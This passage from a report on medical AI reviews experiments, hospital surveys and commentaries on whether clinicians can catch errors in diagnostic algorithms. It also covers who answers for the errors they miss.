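In those two experiments, clinicians had a fairly good AI and used too little of its advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians would notice an AI getting worse (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*). Their 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heartbeats and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

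The AI's advice was right for 90% of the first block of ten recordings, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the last. The researchers edited the advice by hand to produce these rates. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they heard the recording. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Requiring an answer first is a cognitive forcing technique, meant to stop people from adopting the AI's advice without thinking.

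Participants' final answers were 81% correct in the first block and 58% correct in the last. The advice in the last block was always wrong, so every correct answer there went against it. In that block, participants who saw the advice first gave 155 correct answers out of 240 (65%), compared with 125 out of 240 (52%) for those who judged first.

Among participants who judged first, accuracy at recognising abnormal heart sounds before seeing the advice did not decline significantly across the four blocks. From the second block onwards, their final accuracy was lower than this unassisted accuracy, so they must have changed some correct answers after seeing the advice.

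Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Those who judged first became less confident in their initial answers, although these were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

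They propose two standards for successful oversight: a clinician with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the clinician alone. In the first block, participants failed the first standard, since copying the AI would have given them 90%. In the other three blocks, they beat the failing AI but did worse than unassisted physicians.

The study is small, and 18 of the participants were final-year medical students. It found no effect of experience, but with only 11 experienced doctors it could easily have missed one. Schlicker and colleagues describe no feedback after each recording, so participants could judge the AI only against what they heard. Hospital doctors sometimes learn the outcome, but often much later.

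### Why judging first did not help

It is surprising that judging first failed, because the lung radiologists at Urbanside also judged first and made good use of the software's marks. The result in the last heart-sound block gives no support to the idea that judging first protects against a failing AI. It does not show that judging first is harmful either, because the gap was little more than one recording in ten per participant and individual scores varied widely.

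Clinicians who judge a case before seeing the AI's output form their first opinion without its influence, but they must still decide which opinion to keep when the AI disagrees. The lung radiologists could settle a disagreement by going back to the scan. The heart-sound participants could only replay the same recording, and they believed that the AI was right 96% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues also had some radiologists read every case before seeing the AI's probabilities, and found no evidence that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses.

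A hospital might still want clinicians to judge a case before they see the algorithm's advice. Schlicker and colleagues point out that this may help preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes more time. As a safeguard, it probably works best where clinicians can consult further evidence when they disagree with the algorithm.

### Doctors who could have learned from recoveries

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports experiments in which physicians did get feedback after every patient. A total of 223 physicians, recruited online, imagined treating a rare disease with a drug still under development. The AI, the disease and the drug were all fictitious. An "AI" label classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

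Recovery rates did not depend on the patients' labels. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100, where the correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

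| | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

With the working drug, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated. Treating them would have produced six or seven more recoveries.

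The physicians' decisions limited what they could learn. A physician who treats 27 of 30 "high sensitivity" patients sees only three without the drug, too few to judge how many patients would recover without it. With the useless drug, the physician might see 19 of the 27 recover and take this as proof that it works. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality, and they found the same pattern in the general public in an earlier study. The physicians had a better comparison among the "low sensitivity" patients, most of whom went without the useless drug, but still rated it 47.

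The two experiments are stronger evidence about learning from outcomes than about AI in particular. Some of the overestimation would probably have happened without an AI, but no group saw the same labels from a human colleague, or no labels, to test this. The label did make a difference, because it was the only difference between the two groups of patients. The physicians had no medical history or biological explanation to help them question the label. Vinas and colleagues advise caution about applying the results to real decisions.

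### Explanations on chest X-rays

Explaining an AI's advice might help clinicians who cannot tell when the AI is wrong. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) reports an experiment in which physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Some of the X-rays also had marks showing where the suggested condition was visible. The researchers labelled the advice as coming either from an AI or from an experienced radiologist. The physicians who benefited from correct, explained advice were those who did not specialise in reading X-rays.

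All of the advice in that experiment was correct, so anything that made physicians follow it more often would look helpful. The same marks might also make wrong advice more convincing, which the experiment could not detect. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an earlier chest X-ray experiment that varied both whether the advice was correct and whether it was attributed to an "AI" or a "radiologist". Researchers need to test both correct and incorrect advice to distinguish justified trust from a general willingness to agree.

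Explanations have inconsistent effects across the wider literature. The 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affected performance, which improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two. Of ten studies of clinicians' attitudes, four found that explanations increased trust, three found that they reduced it and three found no effect. In some of these studies, trust fell because the explanation accompanied wrong advice, so less trust can be a good result. Explanations seem most likely to help when they give the clinician something to check, such as a mark on an X-ray.

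### Which clinicians benefit

An average effect near zero can mean that AI helps some clinicians and harms others. Experience seems the obvious way to tell the two groups apart, and it mattered a good deal in a mammogram experiment described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions from a simulated AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

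| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. A hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would not have seen how much they differed when the suggestions were wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions.

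Other experiments offer little help in predicting who will benefit. A later analysis of Agarwal and colleagues' data found that neither a radiologist's characteristics nor their accuracy without AI predicted how AI affected their performance. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they considered the AI affected how often they gave the drug. Mahdavi et al. (2026), however, found that cardiologists with more confidence in AI tools needed to be surer of their own diagnosis before they disregarded the AI's.

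A manager therefore can't choose good overseers by seniority or enthusiasm alone. It would be better to test each clinician on prepared cases, some of which include wrong advice.

### What changes outside the laboratory

Clinicians may try less hard in an experiment because no patient is waiting for the result, but Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence against this. They randomly offered some radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference. The participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally reported on the same patients. For radiologists who normally work alone at a remote screen, the experiment was much like their usual work. Lack of effort is a stronger objection to Vinas and colleagues' experiment, which used imaginary patients.

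A bonus is also a poor substitute for the consequences doctors face in practice. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who go against the AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. That risk would give them a reason to follow the AI. Participants in these experiments faced no such risk, so laboratory results might underestimate how often doctors accept wrong advice. On the other hand, participants worked alone, without the kind of support Hart got from a physician over the sepsis alert.

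Experiments also make errors far more common than a hospital would tolerate.

| Experiment | Tool and date | Errors in the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 227 radiologists | CheXpert, 2019 | Its own errors |
| Mammograms, 27 radiologists | Simulated AI | 12 of the last 40 cases |
| Heart sounds, 48 participants | Hand-edited advice, 2023–24 | 20 of 40 cases |
| Imaginary drug, 223 physicians | Fictitious AI, results published in 2026 | The labels meant nothing |

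In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists were about 60 percentage points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. If 30% of suggestions are wrong, their overall accuracy is 18 points lower than it would be with an AI that is always right. If only 2% are wrong, it is 1.2 points lower, which the benefit of good suggestions could easily outweigh. The experiments can show how clinicians respond to an error, but not how much harm such errors cause in hospitals. Rare errors may also be harder to catch, because people stop looking for them. Participants in the heart-sound experiment had 20 chances in 40 to notice the decline and mostly failed to.

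Clinicians neglected a good AI in some experiments and followed a bad one in others, and the same person can do both. A doctor who puts a patient's risk at 45% and gives an AI signal with a likelihood ratio of 6 only a quarter of its proper weight will still move to 56%, a small shift that changes the answer from no to yes if the doctor has to choose one.

Most of these tools produced a number, a label or a mark, whereas language models write out a case for their diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes a plausible but untested concern that fluent, assured wording makes automation bias more likely. A trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave doctors six written cases and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how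 to evaluate its output. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, these doctors averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial does not show whether doctors would have done better without it. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint in which very few of 225 physicians noticed that written advice had been manipulated.

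Systems newer than ChatGPT-4o can use much more of a patient's record. In a 2026 study mentioned by Hindustan Times, MIRA, an autonomous system working from simulated electronic records, correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for physicians. CheXpert had only the X-ray, so radiologists could add the clinical history. As AI systems use the history too, doctors will have less separate information to contribute. The two opinions will also rest on more of the same information, so agreement between them will be weaker evidence that both are right.

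## Surveys, audits and incident reports from institutions

Researchers at Michigan found that Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of septic patients there, although Epic had reported much better accuracy. A hospital that doesn't test a model on its own patients relies on the vendor's figures and on clinicians who notice errors one at a time. Surveys give some idea of how many hospitals run such tests, but the hospitals' answers are self-reported.

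### How many US hospitals test their algorithms

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their information technology every year. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into the electronic record in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Its broad definition of predictive AI includes traditional statistical scores and tools that predict missed appointments, as well as sepsis models.

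Hospitals that used such models also estimated how many of them someone had evaluated with data from the hospital or its health system.

| Kind of check, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Only about 3% to 5% of hospitals remain in each row, so very few reported testing none of their models. Many more didn't know. Chief information officers typically answered the survey, and if they don't know whether a model has been tested for bias, the nurses who receive its alerts probably don't either.

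Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share that checked them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Both shares vary widely by type of hospital.

| Hospitals that checked all or most models, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
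| Critical access (small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| All others | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Using the market-leading record vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Using another vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

In 2023, 44% of independent hospitals had checked the accuracy of most of their models, compared with 66% of hospitals in larger systems. Over the next year, the gap grew from 22 percentage points to 35.

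Money and staff probably explain much of why some hospitals test predictive models locally and others don't. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* describes an analysis of the previous year's survey, in which hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to report local testing. Hospitals that built their own models were also more likely to report it than those that used an algorithm from their record vendor, and a hospital that can build a model usually has people who can test one. The hospitals least able to test a vendor's model may also have the most reason to doubt that the vendor's figures apply to their patients.

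Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely, and extra staff would not solve this. Suppose a hospital treats 40 patients with sepsis in a year and its model flags 24 of them. The measured sensitivity is 60%, but the true value could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%. The hospital would need several years of data, or a larger partner, to tell a mediocre model from a fairly good one.

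### What hospitals mean by testing

A hospital in a large system can count a test on the whole system's data as its own, even if it treated few of the patients. That may hide differences between sites. Michigan and Emory needed very different thresholds for the second version of Epic's model, and two hospitals under one owner could also need different ones.

In Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* of 25 health-system executives, 92% said their organisations evaluated AI tools from outside companies before using them. Some ran formal test cases with the vendor and others held a limited pilot, so the 92% covers a wide range of effort.

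A more serious limitation is that the national survey covers only tests of the algorithm itself. Its example of an accuracy test is measuring sensitivity or specificity, and its example of a bias test is checking whether the algorithm raises false alarms equally often for different patient groups. A hospital could do both for every model it owns without learning how often its staff catch a wrong output.

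When asked who was accountable for evaluating predictive AI models, 66% of the hospitals named a dedicated committee or task force, 60% named department leaders, and three-quarters named more than one party. The survey also listed senior executives, other committees and IT staff as possible answers, but not the clinicians who use the output. So hospitals assign the testing of models to managers and committees, while the treating clinician usually has to catch individual errors.

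### More tools, and few figures on how hospitals check them

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals in the 2025 survey used generative AI, which produces new text, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of consultations. More than half of hospitals (54%) used some kind of AI for clinical decision support, and 41% used predictive tools to recommend treatments.

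The figures for predictive AI use, 71% and later 69%, are not comparable, so they are not good evidence that hospitals were abandoning predictive models. The later figure includes models that run outside the electronic record. For models built into the record, the 2025 figure is only 57%. Chang and colleagues excluded hospitals that answered "don't know", whereas Richwine and colleagues counted them as non-users, which lowers the percentage. The wording of the question also changed.

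Richwine and colleagues report on use and suppliers but not on testing, so the 2024 figures remain the more useful guide to how hospitals check their models. Those figures cover only predictive AI, so they don't show how many hospitals test the generative tools that spread quickly the following year.

Clinicians seem to know little about any rules for using generative AI. TechTarget's *Survey* reports on a March 2026 poll of 203 physicians and 152 nurses, in which 48% used generative AI at work every day but only 27% said their organisation had published a policy on it. Among those who knew of a policy, 35% knew of guidelines for checking the accuracy of the output, and 22% (about 6% of everyone polled) knew of a policy that set out the responsibilities of clinicians and AI tools. Wolters Kluwer Health, which published the results, sells reference material to clinicians and has an interest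 in showing a need for trusted content. Some organisations may also have had policies that their staff had never seen, though these would be little help to a clinician deciding whether to rely on a draft.

### Twelve deployments with no reported oversight

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the system once it was in use.

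Yesil's title and his statement that human oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live both claim much more than this finding supports. Researchers who write about an algorithm's accuracy may not think to mention the nurse who reviews its list every week. The nurse behind the heart-failure list and Penda's managers are both examples of such oversight.

Twelve studies is also a small sample. If one deployment in five reported such a mechanism, a random sample of 12 would still include none about 7% of the time, and there is no reason to think these 12 were chosen at random. The review is better evidence that researchers leave oversight out of their papers than that hospitals lack it.

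The survey result that 79% of US hospitals monitor at least some models after launch is consistent with the review, because a data team can recalculate a model's accuracy each month without talking to clinicians. The team would probably notice a fall in sensitivity, but not that nurses had started dismissing alerts without reading them. At Michigan, nurses' complaints led the hospital to switch off the Epic alerts.

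*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, argues that researchers have said often enough that monitoring is desirable and should now work out how to do it. The unanswered questions it lists include how to audit a model when the right answers arrive late or for only a few patients, and which measurements should lead a hospital to act. Without an agreed trigger, a hospital can watch a model's performance decline for months without deciding when to intervene. The review also recommends measuring over-reliance, alert fatigue and loss of skill alongside accuracy.

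Hospitals can't rely on FDA clearance to fill the gap. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, he could link 34 to a registered prospective trial, and 12 had posted results. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission.

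The true number is probably somewhat higher, because a trial record that doesn't name the product is easy to miss. Some devices resemble ones that researchers have tested, although the two versions of Epic's model show that similar products can differ a lot. The count also leaves out software that the FDA does not treat as a device. Even so, three in 1,357 is so few that a hospital choosing a cleared product should assume nobody has shown that it helps patients, unless the vendor can point to a trial.

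### What clinicians say about being the overseer

Under the law, hospitals should give overseers suitable training, but clinicians may experience this training as another burden. The subtitle of Van Voorst's 2024 letter about human oversight, "Balancing Digital Literacy and Professional Strain", refers to this tension. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a commentary based on workshops and hospital fieldwork, argues that continual "digital literacy" training adds to clinicians' workload and creates a false sense of security, because they are still not software specialists. It also argues that the idea of a human overseer makes one person responsible for a complicated ethical problem, even though some overseers cannot challenge the AI's result.

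The trial in Pakistan partly supports this, because flawed advice made even AI-trained doctors less accurate. But the trial had no untrained group to compare against, so training may still have helped.

The commentary is less convincing if it means that only a software specialist could challenge an algorithm. The Dutch dermatologists knew how to interpret a high score without understanding the code, because they knew their software's typical errors. Hans, the Danish cardiologist, could reject the prediction for Peter because he knew the patient's history. A short briefing on a tool's typical errors and missing data might help more than a general course on AI, though it would not help the Estonian laboratory staff, who had nothing to compare the results with.

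Staff at one National Health Service (NHS) trust in the English West Midlands also worried about responsibility. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 25 people and held focus groups with 15 more. The participants were 28 clinicians, six developers and six administrators.

| View | Participants out of 40 |
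|---|---|
| Clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes | 28 |
| Developers or the institution should share accountability | 23 |
| Over-reliance on AI is a concern | 20 |
| A person must review AI recommendations | 20 |
| AI systems must include checks and balances | 17 |

The first two numbers add up to 51, so at least 11 people held both views. The views are compatible because a doctor can accept the main responsibility for a patient and still think the company should answer for a faulty product. One doctor who signs treatment orders wondered "how much of that blame falls on the developers" when the AI's advice is wrong.

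Some participants described checking the AI's output. A biomedical scientist said that staff found the AI under-reading certain blood-cell abnormalities in patients from minority groups, and then double-checked everything. Another described software that flagged oddly shaped red blood cells as a possible sign of a rare anaemia but gave no reason, so staff had to investigate by hand. Staff also reported that voice-based triage tools flagged too few patients with strong regional accents. These reports could help guide an audit, but Nouis and colleagues did not test any of the software.

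Of the 58 people invited, 18 did not take part, and junior staff may have held back in focus groups with their seniors. About a third of the discussion concerned operational tools such as bed-management dashboards, whose errors have different consequences from a missed cancer. In its results on transparency and bias, the paper gives 16 of 40 participants as 66.7%, which would be correct for a group of 24.

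### Trust falls as patients get sicker

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. Seventy-five percent said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward. Only 47% would do so for a deteriorating ward patient, 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care, and 44% for an emergency patient without a diagnosis.

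Most respondents (79%) agreed that over-reliance on AI puts patients at risk. The same proportion said that understanding an AI's output increased their trust in it. Ten of the 11 interviewees preferred an alert that let them opt in to a suggested change over one that made them opt out. The two alerts were also worded differently, so the preference may not have been about opting in.

Darla and colleagues suggest that future studies test introducing AI gradually, starting with less serious cases, where trust is highest. That would limit the harm from early mistakes. But high trust is a doubtful reason for choosing those cases, because people who trust a tool may check it less. Patients with less serious conditions also stand to gain least from an early warning.

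The 57 respondents answered questions about mock alerts and a hypothetical patient with septic shock, and 35 of them had never used AI in clinical practice. Several of the researchers also work on a trial of this kind of alert.

Clinicians' stated views of AI have been a poor guide to how they use it. All three departments at Urbanside liked AI, but only one regularly acted on it, and participants in the heart-sound experiment hardly lost trust in an AI that was failing. A nurse in the UK study said she wanted to check serious alerts against her own judgment, and that otherwise she felt she was "just blindly following an algorithm". She may well check every time, but an interview cannot show whether she still does so at the end of a busy night shift, or what she does about patients who never trigger an alert.

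One way to find out would be to compare clinicians' accounts of how they check a tool with records of what they opened, measured or ordered after each output, but none of these three studies did that.

### Why accepted errors rarely become AI incidents

When a patient comes to harm, the hospital's incident report can reveal a failure of oversight only if somebody discovers that the decision was wrong, knows that an algorithm was involved, finds out what it displayed, and concludes that it contributed to the harm.

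Staff at the UK trust were particularly worried about the third step. Clinicians thought about accountability in terms of the Serious Incident Framework, the trust's process for investigating serious harm, and were concerned that it did not include the AI's audit logs. Staff also doubted whether the logs could feed into the NHS Spine, the national system that connects health records. Without that connection, old cases would be harder to review. An investigator without the log would see that a doctor had missed a tumour, but would have no reason to ask whether the AI had marked the scan as clear.

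Errors that clinicians catch are much easier to report than errors they miss, because whoever noticed the problem knows that the software caused it. In a hypothetical year, an algorithm produces 200 wrong outputs, of which clinicians reject 120 and accept 80. If clinicians reported only the errors they caught, the record would omit the 80 they accepted.

| | Wrong outputs | Reported as AI incidents |
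|---|---|---|
| Clinician rejected the output | 120 | 30 |
| Clinician accepted the output | 80 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 35 |

A clinician caught the error in 30 of the 35 reports (86%), but the true figure is 60%. A manager who read only the reports would greatly overestimate how well the safeguard worked. The hospital would have either missed most of the accepted errors or recorded them as ordinary missed diagnoses.

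Routine logs don't solve this on their own. One administrator said the trust logged "every recommendation the AI makes and whether staff follow or override it", and investigated both the algorithm and the users if it saw consistent errors. Many hospitals do less, but when staff follow a wrong recommendation, this kind of log records only that they followed it.

Even a complete report may not settle whether the fault lay with the software or with its user. A developer at the trust asked whether a triage system giving a patient the wrong priority would count as a user error or an algorithmic fault, and called for an agreed way to flag such cases. The Danish prediction for Peter is an example, because either the staff's coding or the software could have caused the gap in his data. If Hans had believed the prediction, an investigator could have blamed the data entry, the software or Hans. Any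 statistic on the share of AI incidents caused by "use" therefore depends heavily on how the people classifying the reports treat joint decisions.

Fear of blame probably skews the record in the same direction. A junior doctor at the trust, who used AI to read chest X-rays, feared that if it wrongly led to invasive tests, "patients might blame me, not the system". Doctors who override the AI may also have reason to worry, since research suggests that they could be more likely to lose a malpractice case. Clinicians look careful when they report a software error they caught, but to report one they accepted, they have to admit they missed it, and they may be the only ones who know the software was involved.

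## Whether one clinician can serve as the safeguard

The treating clinician may be the only person who knows that an algorithm influenced a decision. A hospital that relies on the individual clinician for oversight therefore needs good reason to believe that the clinician can catch the algorithm's errors. Several commentaries published in 2026 argue that hospitals often lack such a reason, because a clinician's presence is not enough to ensure that errors are caught.

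### Four conditions, and four others

In the 2026 Duke Health commentary *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, published in npj Digital Medicine, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out four conditions for effective oversight. They say the clinician must know the system, have enough time to check its output, have the authority to question it, and be able to intervene in practice.

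A clinician who has the authority to intervene may still be unable to do so. Penda's clinicians could always change a treatment plan, but at first the AI check reached them too late, after they had explained the plan to the patient.

Sterz and colleagues describe four conditions a person needs to meet to reduce a risk: causal power (an available action that would avert the risk), epistemic access (knowing about the risk and the action), self-control and fitting intentions.

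| Van de Sande and colleagues | Closest match in Sterz and colleagues | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Epistemic access | Epistemic access also covers the situation, such as the patient's condition |
| Time to assess outputs | Self-control | A person can lose concentration through boredom as well as haste |
| Authority to challenge | Causal power | Permission to object is not enough if nobody acts on objections |
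| Practical ability to intervene | Causal power | Knowing which action would work counts as epistemic access |
| No equivalent | Fitting intentions | The overseer must want to reduce the risk |

Van de Sande and colleagues' list is easier for a hospital to use, because a manager can check whether the rota leaves time for review. But it leaves out doctors' motives. These matter if a doctor earns fees from the software's maker, as some of van Voorst's interviewees did, or follows the AI mainly to avoid a lawsuit.

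Sterz and colleagues also argue that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. On this account, it makes little sense to blame a clinician who could not have known about an error or prevented it, although a court might still find that clinician liable.

Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, add that a hospital should judge whether the conditions are adequate for each checking task. A nurse might have enough time to check an alert but not a long discharge summary that draws on weeks of notes. They developed the idea from 64 Reddit threads, only seven of which dealt with AI documentation or communication, so it is a proposal for hospitals to test.

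### How often hospitals meet the conditions

Few of the clinicians in the field studies knew how their software worked. None of the TREWS users interviewed fully understood the model, and the Estonian laboratory staff couldn't say how theirs reached its results. The Dutch dermatologists managed without this knowledge because they knew their software's typical errors. Explanations do not reliably help clinicians spot errors. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly protect them.

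Clinicians at several sites were short of time. Breast radiologists at Urbanside spent less than three minutes on each patient and dismissed most of the software's marks. But giving clinicians more time may not be enough. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality research, warns that if an AI rarely makes mistakes, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur.

A clinician's authority depends on rank and on the consequences of using it. Duke's rapid response nurses had limited power to press a doctor who disagreed. Doctors have more formal power, but research suggests that overriding the AI could make them more likely to lose a malpractice case.

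The clinician also needs the practical ability to intervene. Hart could withhold the fluids but needed a physician to change the treatment. Intervening requires more when software can carry out several steps by itself. According to *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, an overseer of such a system may need to know what it has already done, what it will do next and how to stop it.

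The four conditions also have to hold at the same time. If each held independently for 90% of outputs, all four would hold for 66%. They are unlikely to be independent, because a busy shift leaves less time to check an output and makes it harder to reach a colleague.

These findings come from different tools and hospitals. They make the four conditions plausible, but they don't show how many more errors clinicians would catch if a hospital met all of them.

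### Who answers for a missed error

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. A doctor who overrides it must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and may be liable for delaying a cancer diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right.

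Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that having a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. Doctors already at the limits of their time and attention must then take final responsibility for a complex system while also caring for patients.

Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, similarly fears that doctors will become a "liability sink", the obvious target when a patient seeks damages, according to *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026). Part of the problem is that courts in England and Wales have not treated software as a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act, although the law is not entirely settled. A patient harmed by standalone AI therefore may not be able to use the Act to hold its maker liable without proving fault. Phillips says negligence law is more flexible, because a court can ask who owed the patient a duty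 and whose failure caused the harm. The court could find the developer or the hospital liable, but the patient would have to trace the cause through a complicated supply chain.

Elish uses "moral crumple zone" to describe anyone who takes the blame for a system's failure. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A clinician who takes the blame protects the system's reputation instead.

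The newsletter article *AI Is Already Writing in NHS Records. Who Pays When It's Wrong?* describes a possible example. In 2025, a healthy man in London was invited to diabetic eye screening because an AI tool called Annie had written a false diagnosis of diabetes into his record. The tool had also invented a "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road". An NHS representative called the episode "a one-off case of human error". A member of staff had noticed problems in the draft, become distracted, and saved the original instead of the corrected version.

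The official explanation describes the last step accurately, but it barely covers why the tool generated a false diagnosis or why the wrong version was so easy to save. The staff member knew enough to spot the problem and had the authority to correct it, so more training on AI errors would probably not have helped. A nurse found the mistake the day after the invitation arrived, when she questioned the entry and reviewed it with the patient.

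But if responsibility is spread more widely, the hospital could blame the vendor, the vendor could blame the hospital for ignoring its instructions, and the doctor could blame both. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. It is a serious objection to vaguely shared responsibility, but a weaker one if each party has a definite job. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that developers document a tool's limits and validate updates, hospitals test and monitor it, and clinicians interpret its output for the individual patient.

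*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to identify who remains answerable for an important AI-assisted decision and ask for a human to reconsider it. The treating doctor could be that person without also being liable for a faulty update that nobody had told them about.

### Whether the clinician's check is only symbolic

Abulibdeh and colleagues go further than Toro-Tobon and colleagues. In a Lancet viewpoint summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *Who's really in the loop?*, they say that the human in the loop offers "symbolic reassurance" more than real protection, for three reasons. AI can spread existing inequalities on an unprecedented scale. A single reviewer, whom the rules assume to be neutral, can miss harms to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. Clinicians also work under constraints that stop them from questioning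 outputs properly.

They add that continuous human review is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where each clinician has very many patients. But people interviewed for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* considered local expert review essential, because developers often train models on data from richer countries. Both could be right, in which case the countries that most need this review would have too few clinicians to provide it.

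Clinicians do catch errors in some settings, so "symbolic" is too strong as a general description. In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had labelled normal. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite a review of 1,469 visits to Kenyan primary-care clinics, in which a language model gave actively harmful advice in 115. The advice reached the final notes in 67 of those visits. Clinicians left it out in the other 48, though not necessarily because they recognised the danger. Even if all 48 count as catches, clinicians stopped the harmful advice in fewer than half of the 115 visits, which is better than a symbolic check but much worse than a reliable one.

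Abulibdeh and colleagues' point about inequality is harder to answer. A conscientious doctor who reviews one patient at a time may be unable to notice that an algorithm consistently underestimates illness in one group.

### Van Voorst's objection to the rules

Van Voorst objects to how regulations on "ethical AI" describe the decision. As she reads them, the algorithm calculates and an independent human then judges the result. This description doesn't fit the Dutch dermatologists she studied, because the software had become part of how they judged, or the Estonian staff, who had no independent basis for a judgment. She concludes that the assumption that a human can step in whenever the AI makes an error is often wrong and can be dangerous to rely on.

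She also draws on studies of policing and criminal justice in which human supervisors rarely used their own judgment. Unlike doctors, those supervisors usually could not examine the person again, so the comparison with medicine is loose. The rules also recognize that people can be influenced, since the EU AI Act includes a warning to overseers about automation bias.

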